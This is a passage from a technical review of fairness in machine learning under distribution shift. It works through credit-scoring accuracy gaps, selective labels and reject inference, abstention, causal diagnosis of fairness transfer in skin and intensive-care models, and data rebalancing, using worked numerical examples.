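To test for approximation error, Blattner and Nelson trained new models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit file. As the table shows, neither separate models nor equal weighting changed the gaps by more than a few thousandths. Sample size can't explain the gaps. Minority applicants made up 22.9% of the training data, or about 84,000 people, so the density ratio could not exceed 4.4. When the non-minority sample was cut to the size of the minority one, its AUC fell only from 0.887 to 0.884. The separate models also used much the same variables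 in much the same way, which suggests that default follows similar patterns in both groups. Differences in how well a model could recognise the groups didn't explain the gaps either. The more complex algorithms predicted minority status better than a simple logistic regression did, but their accuracy gaps were about as wide.

The contents of the files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people with a past serious default. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine classes by the thickness of the file, its record of defaults and whether it included a mortgage. Differences in how the groups were spread over these classes accounted for 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for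 low-income applicants.

The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no record of default. In thin, clean files, for example, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority ones. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often omit, did not reduce this gap. Blattner and Nelson suspect that the cause is irreducible error, since other research has found that the incomes of minority and poorer workers are more exposed to recessions. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out others, and they say that other data, such as bank-account records, might still help.

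The last row of the table comes from an economic model of a lender who sees two noisy signals of each applicant's risk, the credit score and everything else. To estimate the model, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how borderline applicants would repay. US regulators periodically examine banks' lending in poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more freely just before an examination, so Blattner and Nelson used the extra loans to measure this. In the estimated model, the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. If their scores became equally precise, the gap in approval rates would shrink from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points.

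Their abstract gives the reduction as about half for "disadvantaged groups", but the approval gap for low-income applicants would shrink only from 17.8 points to 17.0. Better scores would reveal bad risks among them as well as good ones. The low-income estimate is also less reliable than the one for minority applicants, because examinations had a weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants. All these figures assume normally distributed risks and noise and a perfectly competitive market, so I trust the direction of the effect for minority applicants more than its exact size.

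A smaller, more recent test gives some reason to keep trying better models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) combined logistic regression with a more flexible model. The hybrid's AUC was 0.840 for thin-file borrowers and 0.869 for all borrowers. It improved on logistic regression by 0.058 for thin files but only 0.015 overall, so part of the difficulty in that dataset came from the model. However, the thin-file estimates are rough because only 2.4% of those cases were positives.

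Blattner and Nelson's result shows a limit to treating fairness as robustness, because a group can have tens of thousands of training examples, and so be in-distribution, and still get worse predictions. Suppose 100 applicants have identical thin files and 20 of them will default. Any rule that uses only the file and treats them alike makes at least 20 mistakes. Data on a million more such borrowers would give a more precise estimate of the 20% rate but wouldn't identify the defaulters. Robust training wouldn't identify them either, because it only changes how much each training example counts. But if bank-account records divide the 100 into 80 people with a 5% default rate and 20 with an 80% rate, approving the 80 and refusing the 20 produces only eight mistakes. Noise that looks irreducible may therefore be irreducible only with the inputs the lender has.

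### Applicants who never got a loan

All the checks on errors need outcomes, and a lender has outcomes only for people it funded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Hidden Tails* analyses a cohort of 390,644 applications that LendingClub received in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans to this cohort, and 8,644 of them defaulted, a rate of 16%. If it had funded everyone, the default rate could have been anything from 2%, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 89%, if none had.

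Checking fairness only among borrowers can be misleading. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that equal results among accepted people don't imply equal results among all applicants. In the extreme case, a lender tests whether applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in each group, but includes only people who got loans. The approval rate is then 100% in every group, however many good payers the lender turned away.

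Lenders have long tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. The simplest version trains a model on funded loans and uses its predictions as the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) sets out the two assumptions that justify this. Selection on observables means that, among applicants with identical files, the funding decision is unrelated to whether they would repay, so the refused and funded populations differ only by covariate shift. Positivity means that every kind of applicant has some chance of getting a loan. It fails for a group that the lender never funds, and the density ratio is then unbounded.

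Satisfying one of these assumptions tends to make the other harder to satisfy. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, consider selection on observables plausible when a scoring model makes every decision, and doubtful when staff overrule it for reasons that the file doesn't record. But a model with a fixed cut-off refuses everyone above it, which violates positivity. Staff who make exceptions approve some loans above the cut-off, though often because they know something that the file doesn't show.

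Other methods replace one assumption with another. Parcelling, for instance, assumes that refused applicants default more often than funded ones with the same score, by a margin the lender has to choose. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) uses an outlier detector to infer outcomes only for refused applicants who resemble the known cases. This is prudent, but it provides no outcomes for the applicants who are furthest out-of-distribution.

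Kozodoi and colleagues could test such methods properly because an online lender, Monedo, had approved some loans at random. On those loans, a model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter reduced it to 0.668, and their own method, which infers outcomes for selected refused applicants, raised it to 0.817. They call the potential of reject inference modest, and the gains in evaluation were larger. Estimates of AUC from accepted applicants alone were typically off by 0.12. The error fell to 0.01 when they repeatedly drew outcomes for refused applicants at random, using prior estimates of each person's default risk. In one of their simulations, they predicted from a test on accepted applicants that 1.4% of approved loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

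Fairness estimates have similar problems. Coston and colleagues simulated funding decisions and defaults for 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, so they knew every outcome. For every method they tried, testing only on funded applicants understated the difference in predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and others. This was a favourable case because the simulation used selection on observables.

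Filling in the missing outcomes can also create a gap. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when a lender compares the groups' repayment rates, imputation shifts the difference by

r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the average error in the imputed repayment rate of those refused. Suppose the lender refuses 60% of people with short histories and 20% of people with long ones, and overestimates repayment by 10 points in both groups. The comparison then flatters short histories by 6 − 2 = 4 points, even though the imputation was equally wrong for everyone. *Reject Inference* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that if past refusals were unfair to a protected group, inferring outcomes from them may amplify the bias.

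A lender can try to estimate from its own records how biased its sample is, using a statistical approach that relies on a "shadow variable", which predicts default but played no direct part in the decision to lend. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable, either there or in a second, much larger case. He explains that such variables will rarely exist because a lender trying to predict default has every reason to use whatever predicts it.

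Such assumptions are sometimes unnecessary. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider every possible set of missing outcomes. In some cases they can construct a replacement for the current model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the refused applicants' outcomes would have been. When the records don't allow this, the lender needs new evidence.

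The obvious way to get this data is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. Blattner recommends this in Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) and says some financial technology companies already do it. In experiments on three datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates's *The Illusion of Improvement* (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to reveal how badly past refusals had distorted the model. Ordinary accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, but the quality of the model's rejections improved when it approved some. The paper puts the cost of approving a minimal share at close to zero, but that must depend on how many people a lender refuses. For LendingClub in 2012, approving 2% of rejected applicants would have meant about 6,700 extra loans, an increase of 13%. A small group may also need a higher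 rate of random approval than everyone else, or the experiment will include too few of its members to support any conclusions about them.

### Sending unusual applicants to a person

A cautious lender might let the model decide familiar cases and send the rest to a loan officer. Researchers call this abstention or selective classification. One argument for it comes from earlier work, cited in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), showing that a model can't always satisfy equalized odds if it has to decide every case.

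But a rule based on unfamiliarity won't affect all groups equally. Suppose the lender refers the 5% of applicants who are furthest from its training data. Out of 10,000 applicants, these might be 285 (3%) of the 9,500 with long histories and 215 (43%) of the 500 with short ones. If automatic approval takes a minute and review takes a week, people with short histories may lose a house or a car they wanted to buy, even if the officers' decisions are excellent. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the result as a two-track process, in which some people get decisions made with the model's help and others get decisions made by humans alone.

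Abstention can also widen the gap in error rates among the cases the model keeps. Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 applications from each group and gets 70 wrong for applicants with long histories and 140 wrong for those with short ones. The lender refers 100 applicants with long histories, including 40 of the model's mistakes, which leaves an error rate of 3.3% among the other 900. It refers 400 with short histories, including 60 mistakes, which leaves an error rate of 13.3% among the other 600. The gap grows from 7 points to 10 because the model was confident about many of its mistakes on short histories. According to *Unequal Uncertainty*, abstention can even reduce accuracy for the groups that already had the worst results.

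Unequal referral rates don't prove unfairness. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports abstention rates for a model that predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly. With a target of 20%, the model abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for each gender, but on 15% to 18% for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper's explanation is that older pupils get harder questions. A lender could similarly reply that thin files are harder to judge. That may well be true, but the applicant still waits longer, and whether she should have to wait because of the lender's ignorance is a moral question that referral rates can't settle.

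Some methods can reduce the disparity. *FairOD* trains an outlier detector to flag each group at the same rate, prioritizing the riskiest cases within each. For the lender, this would spare many people with short histories a delay, but the model would then decide some cases it has little basis for deciding. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* avoids some abstentions in small subgroups by drawing on the broader groups their members belong to, which works only as well as those groups represent them. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) refers cases for suspected unfairness as well as uncertainty, and gives the reviewer the reason.

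Whichever rule the lender adopts, the fairness test should cover the whole process, including referral rates, waiting times and officers' decisions in each group. Review is most likely to help people with thin files if the officer can ask for new information, such as bank statements or proof of rent payments. An officer who has only the model's inputs may add little but delay. Officers should also record what they learn. If an officer approves someone after a phone call and doesn't record it, the next training set will include the loan but not the reason it was approved, and selection on observables will no longer hold.

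## Identifying the shift and predicting whether fairness will carry over

A model that works equally well for all age groups at one hospital may work less well for some of them at another. If the hospitals differ only in how many patients of each age they have, each group's error rate stays the same, so the gaps between groups do too. Other differences can create gaps. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure for identifying which differences are present and applied it to two models whose fairness had not carried over.

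### Drawing the shift as a graph

The procedure starts with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For example, one of the two models identifies skin conditions from photographs. A patient's age and sex (A) affect which conditions she is likely to have (Y), and all of these affect how her skin looks in a photograph (X). The graph therefore has arrows from A to Y, from A to X and from Y to X.

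The tester then adds a variable S for the environment. It is 0 at the source, where the developers trained the model, and 1 at the target, where a clinic wants to use it. An arrow from S to another variable means that the variable's distribution differs between the two places even among cases with the same values of its other causes:

- S → A: the target has, for example, older patients.
- S → Y: patients of the same age and sex have different conditions, or doctors label them differently.
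- S → X: photographs of the same condition in the same kind of patient look different, perhaps because of the camera.

A shift with more than one of these arrows is a compound shift. For instance, a new imaging device changes the images, and if it is available mainly to people healthier than average, it also changes who appears in the data and how many of them are ill.

The arrows determine which measures are sure to carry over. In this table, V stands for the inputs that the model uses.

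| Measure | What must be the same at source and target |
|---|---|
| Error rate for given inputs | The outcomes of people with the same inputs (Y is independent of S given V) |
| Demographic parity gap | The inputs of people in the same group (V is independent of S given A) |
| Equalized odds gap | The inputs of people with the same group and outcome (V is independent of S given A and Y) |

When the only arrow from S goes to A, the shift is a subpopulation shift, and the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps both stay the same. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a gap can also stay the same by coincidence.

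A group's error rate can rise even when the condition for accuracy holds. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 5% of tidy credit files and 25% of messy ones, in both the old market and the new one. If half the people with short credit histories have messy files in the old market and 80% do in the new one, the group's error rate rises from 15% to 21%, although people with identical files repay at the same rate as before.

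### Testing for arrows after balancing the causes

A simple comparison of the source and target can't show which arrows exist. Suppose a skin condition affects 20% of young patients and 40% of old ones everywhere. If a quarter of the source's patients are old and three quarters of the target's are, the condition affects 25% of patients at the source and 35% at the target. The difference comes entirely from age, so there is no arrow from S to Y. Weighting the patients so that young and old count equally gives 30% in each place.

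Schrouff and colleagues do this for every variable in the graph. They split the data from each place in two and use the first part to train a classifier that predicts, from a variable's causes, which place a case came from. In the second part, they weight each case by the inverse of the estimated probability that it came from its place, which balances the causes across places. They then use a t-test to compare the variable's weighted means between places, and repeat the process on random resamples to make the result more stable. A photograph contains too many numbers for this, so they compare the outputs of a model trained to recognise the condition in it. The test will miss any difference that these outputs leave out, or that changes a distribution without changing its mean.

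When the US skin data was compared with itself, the tests gave false alarms 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Some of the younger acne patients were then removed, making the acne cases about ten years older on average, and the tests correctly detected changes in age and in the skin conditions but none in the photographs.

Testing for an arrow to Y requires outcomes from the target. A tester who has them can measure the fairness gap there directly, so the procedure is mainly useful for explaining a gap and ruling out remedies that won't work. Outcomes are harder to get for a lender entering a new region than for a hospital. The lender can compare applicants and their files immediately, but it must wait to see who defaults, and it will only find out for people it lends to.

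### A skin model in the United States and Colombia

The skin model assigns each case to one of 26 common conditions or "other", using one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies on 12,024 adult cases from a US service that diagnoses patients remotely, then tested them on 1,924 more cases from the same service and 1,843 from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

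| Age | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, Colombia | Test cases, US | Test cases, Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 563 | 314 |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 548 | 340 |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 619 | 419 |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 194 | 226 |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the Colombian gap is about 4 points.

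The Colombian adults were somewhat older, but this explains almost none of the fall in accuracy. If the model had been as accurate for each age group as it was in the US, its overall accuracy among Colombian adults would have been 88.5%, but it was 76.9%. A tester who had assumed a subpopulation shift would have expected the model to do as well in Colombia as in the US.

The tests found arrows from S to all three variables. Besides the difference in age, three of the 27 skin conditions differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex. Among women of 65 and over, for example, the US data had more eczema and psoriasis, and the Colombian data had more actinic keratosis, rough patches caused by sun damage. The photographs also differed. For older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia, although Colombia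 had only 18 such cases. None of the conditions in the table of measures held, so there was no reason to expect fairness to carry over.

Not every gap grew. The largest difference in accuracy between skin-type groups was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, though both datasets had few patients with the darkest skin. A tester who checked only skin type would have concluded that the model was about as fair in Colombia as in the US.

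The age gap was wider, at 21 points, in 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where the frequency of 25 conditions differed. Some of those clinics had confirmed diagnoses by biopsy, and the tests can't distinguish a real difference in disease from a difference in how doctors label it. Adding these cases to the training data hardly helped in Colombia, where the age gap was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the model trained only on US cases, when judged by the model's first choice alone.

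### A correction that failed in another intensive care unit

The second model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will stay more than three days, using data from the first 24 hours. All the patients were treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The source data came from the hospital's medical, surgical and trauma units (17,641 patients), and the target data came from its two cardiac units (10,442 patients).

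Overall accuracy was slightly higher at the target (79.7%) than at the source (78.6%), and the gap between age groups was about 7 points at both. But accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was 78.8% at the source and 83.2% at the target, while no other age group's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points. The gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

Schrouff and colleagues then tried to repair the model by post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's predictions without retraining it. Equalizing the odds across age groups at the source almost eliminated the equalized odds gap there and cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. At the target, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 11.4, probably because it compensated for a pattern of errors at the source that the cardiac units didn't share. Post-processing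 for demographic parity didn't help at the target either. The parity gap there went from 0.066 to 0.078, a change well within the variation between runs.

A hospital that tested the repaired model only in its general units would have thought the problem was solved. This is strong evidence that a fairness repair can backfire, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because Schrouff and colleagues chose cases in which fairness had failed to carry over.

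This shift was also compound. The cardiac patients were older and more often male (65%, compared with 50% at the source), and they differed in five earlier illnesses and in their treatments even after balancing. These differences are to be expected because heart patients go to cardiac units, but the model's input data didn't include the reason for admission.

The tests found no arrow to laboratory results and vital signs, or to length of stay, but this is only weak evidence that these arrows don't exist. A classifier using age, sex, illnesses and treatments correctly predicted a patient's type of unit 87% of the time. Few patients in one type of unit therefore closely resembled patients in the other, and the weighted comparison depended heavily on those few. Schrouff and colleagues warn that such a test may lack the power to detect a difference, and recommend using the procedure to find problems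 rather than to certify that something hasn't changed. The results also depend on the graph, because the tester won't balance a cause that an expert leaves out.

One remedy is to give the model only inputs that satisfy the relevant condition for fairness to carry over. In the intensive-care case, no input met that condition, so the model would make the same prediction for everybody.

### When default rates rise in only one group

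A tester can work out the effect of some simpler shifts exactly. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study changes in how common an outcome is within each group. For example, a disease might spread in one part of the population, or a recession might affect some borrowers more than others. They assume that P(X | Y, A) stays the same, so new defaulters in a group have files like those of its earlier defaulters. Only each group's default rate π changes.

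Suppose the lender from the first section keeps the same model and cut-off while the default rate among people with short histories rises from 20% to 35%.

| | Long histories | Short histories, before | Short histories, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Defaulters refused (TPR) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Repayers refused (FPR) | 3.3% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| All applicants refused | 9% | 18% | 25.9% |
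| Refused applicants who would default (PPV) | 67% | 67% | 81% |
| Wrong decisions | 7% | 14% | 18.9% |

Equalized odds compares the rates at which the lender refuses defaulters and repayers, and neither has changed. The gap is still zero among defaulters and 4.2 points among repayers. The overall refusal rate has changed, because it is an average of those two rates weighted by the default rate:

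refusal rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

For short histories this is 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 7.5% = 25.9%. The demographic parity gap has grown from 9 points to 16.9. Predictive parity, which requires a refusal to be equally reliable in each group, held before the change and now fails, because

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Equalized odds carries over here, which is another form of the earlier result about worst-group risk. When the four groups are defined by credit history and outcome, a change in default rates changes only their shares, so the worst error rate stays at 40%. But if the lender defines groups by credit history alone, worst-group risk rises from 14% to 18.9%. A fairness tester would be correct to report both that equalized odds had not changed and that the gap in overall error rates had widened.

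Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the changes in the groups' default rates offset each other exactly. The same reasoning applies to a nonzero gap. For the lender's gap to stay at 9 points when the default rate among people with short histories rises by 15 points, the rate among people with long histories would have to rise by 13.9 points.

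Equalized odds carries over only if the lender keeps the same decision rule, which it may have good reason to change. After the shift, an applicant with a short history has a 48% chance of default, up from 30%. If the lender updates its probabilities and refuses anyone above 40%, it will turn this applicant down. It will refuse more defaulters and more repayers with short histories than before, and the equalized odds gap will change.

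If P(X | Y, A) is stable, the lender can estimate the new default rate before anyone defaults. It now refuses 25.9% of applicants with short histories, and solving the refusal equation for π gives (25.9 − 7.5) / (60 − 7.5) = 35%. Asiaee and Aryan use similar estimates to choose new cut-offs that restore demographic parity. On simulated data, their method reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but it lowered accuracy by about two points and raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. A cruder method that equalized the groups' rates without correcting the probabilities did nearly as well on demographic parity, with a gap of 0.023. In all their experiments they constructed the shifts to fit their assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show that real shifts behave this way.

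The assumption behind the equation often fails in credit. Refusals could also rise to 25.9% because more applicants have heavy debts, while people with identical files are as likely to default as before. The equation would then give the wrong default rate, and the lender couldn't detect the mistake from applications alone. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that, in general, without an assumption about outcomes given inputs, a bound on the model's risk needs an extra term that can't be identified from unlabelled target data.

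### Guarantees without data from the target

A lender may have to decide whether to use a model in a new market before it has any data from there. It can still calculate how unfair the model could become, if it is willing to assume a limit on the shift. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derived such bounds in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. If only default rates within groups change, and the rate in group g changes by at most B_g, then for two groups

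target gap ≤ source gap + Σ B_g × |TPR_g − FPR_g|,

where the gap is in demographic parity. For the lender, with each default rate free to move by 10 points, the bound is 9 + 5.25 + 5.67 = 19.9 points. The gap would really be this large if defaults rose to 30% among short histories and fell to zero among long ones. In a recession that raised both rates by 10 points, it would be only 8.6 points, slightly smaller than before. The bound is thus too loose to be much use when the groups' rates move in the same direction, as they often do. It is also looser for more accurate models, because their decisions depend more on who will default.

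A second bound covers changes in the inputs, assuming that people in the same group with the same inputs have the same outcomes as before:

target gap ≤ source gap + Σ √(β_g (1 − β_g) Var[ω_g]).

Here β_g is the group's refusal rate, and ω_g is how much more common each kind of file is in that group at the target than at the source. If half of each group's files become 30% more common and the other half 30% less common, the variance of ω_g is 0.09, and the bound on the lender's gap rises from 9 points to 29. A lender would probably reject a model with a possible gap that large, even though the actual gap might hardly change. Once applications arrive, the lender doesn't need this bound, because it can measure demographic parity without knowing who repays.

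Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with changes in US census data, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured fairness between men and women. Changes within a state between 2014 and 2018 looked mostly like changes in the outcome, and the bound for that kind of shift was higher than the real change in the demographic parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. Differences between states looked more like changes in the inputs, and the bound on demographic parity for that kind of shift was useful only for some cut-offs. A tester can't simply add the two bounds for a compound shift, so they wouldn't have covered either of Schrouff and colleagues' cases.

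The audit by Ehyaei and colleagues also covers changes in the inputs, but it limits how far each person's inputs can move instead of how much more common each kind of file can become. In its simplest version, every applicant's file may change by up to a fixed distance. If these changes could push another 5% of repayers with short histories above the cut-off and bring 1% of repayers with long histories below it, the gap between repayers could grow from 4.2 points to 10.2. The audit treats each person's group and outcome as fixed, so it doesn't cover the rise in defaults from 20% to 35%, whatever distance the tester allows. It also becomes uninformative if the distance is large or many applicants are near the cut-off.

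Other methods give guarantees for changes in the population's make-up. These guarantees matter even for a fairness gap between men and women, because a change in the age mix, for example, can change that gap. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of young women, 20% of young men, 10% of older women and 15% of older men. If half the applicants of each sex are young, it refuses 20% of women and 17.5% of men, a gap of 2.5 points. If 80% of each sex are young, the gap is 7 points.

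Shifty, a training method for this situation, needs the new proportions or a range that contains them. It trains a model on half the data and uses the other half to calculate an upper limit on unfairness in the new population, at a chosen level of confidence (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). If the limit is too high, Shifty returns no model. A lender that allows a gap of 5 points might get a model if it knows that 40% to 60% of applicants will be young, since the gap in this example would be at most 4 points. It should not get this model if the share could be 80%. With small samples or strict requirements, Shifty may return nothing even when a model would be fair. The guarantee also assumes that people of a given age are alike in both populations.

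The training method of Taturyan and colleagues, which holds the overall rate of positive predictions near a target t, makes the same kind of assumption but doesn't need to know the new proportions. It trains models on versions of the data with different group shares and averages their predictions, weighting them so that the rate stays near t whatever the shares. If π is now the share of one group, the guarantee has the form

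|rate − t| ≤ ε × (1 + |π − mean| / standard deviation),

where ε combines the permitted deviation and sampling error, and the mean and standard deviation describe the range of shares used in training. For shares spread evenly between 10% and 90%, with ε equal to 1 point, the rate stays within 1 point of the target when the groups are equal in size and within 2.7 points at either end of the range. This is a guarantee about how often the model predicts a positive, not about how often it is right, and stricter limits reduced accuracy more than rival methods did in one of their tests.

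The guarantee is tight because it assumes that only the groups' shares change. A general robustness method might instead consider every distribution within some distance of the training data. Taturyan and colleagues measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. A lender whose training data had 5% short histories would need a distance of 0.9 log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.95) = 2.38 to include every share from 10% to 90%. But that distance also includes populations on which the model's error rate is about 97%. If only the groups' shares can change, the worst error rate in that range is 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 7% = 13.3%. This lower figure is guaranteed only if people within each group stay the same, and in Colombia they did not.

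## Rebalancing or adding data for underrepresented groups

The simplest remedy the two fields share is to change how much each group counts in training. A developer can drop cases from large groups, repeat cases from small ones, or multiply each case's loss by a weight. The aim may be to balance the groups, the outcomes, or every combination of group and outcome.

Balancing the outcomes alone can make group sizes less equal. Suppose a quarter of borrowers default, and group B contains all the defaulters and a third of the repayers. B makes up half of all borrowers. If the developer makes defaulters and repayers equally common, B's share rises to two thirds.

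Joint balancing avoids this by removing the association between group and outcome. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the balanced distribution Q as

Q(X, Y, A) = P(X, Y, A) × P(Y) P(A) / P(Y, A).

The weight P(Y) P(A) / P(Y, A) is how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. For defaulters with short histories in the lender's 10,000 loans, this is 0.105 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 0.525.

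| | Long histories | Short histories |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 8,550 → 8,502.5 (weight 0.994) | 400 → 447.5 (weight 1.119) |
| Defaulted | 950 → 997.5 (weight 1.05) | 100 → 52.5 (weight 0.525) |
| Default rate | 10% → 10.5% | 20% → 10.5% |

Short histories still make up only 5% of the weighted loans. To make all four combinations equally common, the lender would have to weight each defaulter with a short history by 25 and each repayer with a long history by 0.29.

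Both schemes change the default rates the model learns. After joint balancing, the model would put the average default rate for short histories at 10.5% when it is really 20%. This change makes sense if the association comes from how the lender collected its data, but not if people with short histories do default more often. With four combinations of equal size, the model would learn an overall default rate of 50%, so the lender would have to rescale the model's probabilities before using them.

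### Four causal graphs

Schrouff and colleagues ask when joint balancing produces a model that is robust and also optimal. A model is robust in their sense if its average loss stays the same however strong the association between group and outcome becomes. It is optimal if no other model has a lower loss. The answer depends on the causal graph:

| How the data arise | Robust? | Optimal? | Worst-group accuracy after joint balancing |
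|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the relevant inputs, and the group affects only other inputs | Yes | Yes | 83.6% |
| The relevant inputs cause the outcome, and the group affects only other inputs | Yes | No | 39.9% |
| As in the first row, but another attribute is also associated with the outcome | No | No | 55.5% |
| The outcome and the group jointly affect the same input | No | No | 0.0% |

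For the first graph, they trained a model to recognise whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each image had a strip of red or blue noise across the top, and the strip's colour defined the group. In the original training data, 95% of low digits and 10% of high ones had red noise. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, worst-group accuracy was 38.0% for the model trained on these data and 83.6% for the model trained on balanced data.

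The task for the second graph was to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. The researchers marked each review's group by adding one of two nonsense endings to common words such as "the". Balancing only the outcomes gave a worst-group accuracy of 9.2%. Joint balancing raised this to 39.9%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The other two experiments also used digits. For the third graph, the researchers added a green cross whose position was associated with the digit, then balanced the data only by noise colour. The model relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 64.7% when the cross no longer gave information about the digit. For the fourth, digit and group together determined the colour, so that one colour appeared only on low digits. Balancing digit and group couldn't remove this association. A model that treats that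 colour as proof of a low digit will be wrong about every high digit that has it, which would explain the accuracy of zero.

The researchers built these datasets to fit the graphs, so the experiments illustrate the theory but don't show which graph fits a real problem. Credit probably resembles the second graph, since debts help cause defaults. Joint balancing will therefore probably reduce the accuracy of a lender's model somewhat, even when it makes the model more robust.

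### Why balancing can interfere with regularization

Regularization here means adding a penalty to the training loss when predictions depend on the group. Combining it with balancing can be a problem because balancing can create associations that the original data didn't have.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and half of each has high debt. In group A, 10% of people with low debt and 50% of people with high debt default. In group B, the rates are 50% and 90%. Debt is unrelated to group, so a model can use debt without incurring a penalty for predictions that differ between groups. Joint balancing gives more weight to A's defaulters, who mostly have high debt, and to B's repayers, who mostly have low debt. This leaves 60% of A and 40% of B with high debt, so using debt now incurs the penalty, although debt is as relevant to default as before.

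The review experiment showed this effect. On the original data, a strong enough penalty kept accuracy nearly constant as the association between group and outcome varied. On the balanced data, moderate penalties made the model less robust, and accuracy was lower overall. For this graph, Schrouff and colleagues recommend the penalty without balancing.

The results differed for the digits, where the penalty applied to differences between groups among images with the same outcome (as in equalized odds). The penalty made little difference for the first graph and greatly improved worst-group accuracy for the fourth. With the extra green cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the model then relied on the cross alone.

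A developer who doesn't know the graph can learn something from these patterns. In recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the average of 83.9%. Starting from a model pretrained on other images raised it to 72.6%. A penalty on the original data cut it to 14.6%, which suggested that another attribute was involved. This evidence is weak, because the researchers couldn't identify the attribute and worst-group accuracy varied by 17 points between runs.

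### When a group's share matters

Balancing is also pointless if a model does equally well on a group regardless of the group's share of the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how often this happens. They trained models on random samples, then trained them further on datasets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows some of their results from retraining the whole model. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases.

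| Data | Groups | Rise in a group's balanced accuracy as its share goes from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | Male or female | 0.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 points |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 points |
| Skin lesions | Male or female | 5.8 points |
| Online comments | Whether they mention sexual orientation | 9.4 points |
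| Online comments | Whether they mention gender | 2.3 points |

The usual explanations didn't predict these differences consistently. In the comments data, a group's accuracy before the extra training was strongly correlated with its sensitivity to its share (0.93), but in the skin data the two were hardly correlated (0.06). Some groups that were rare in the original training data gained nothing from a larger share.

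Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model represents its members differently from other people with the same outcome. They measure this separation by the total variation distance ε, which is 0 if the two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. If developers retrain only the model's last layer on two datasets with different group shares, then

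change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

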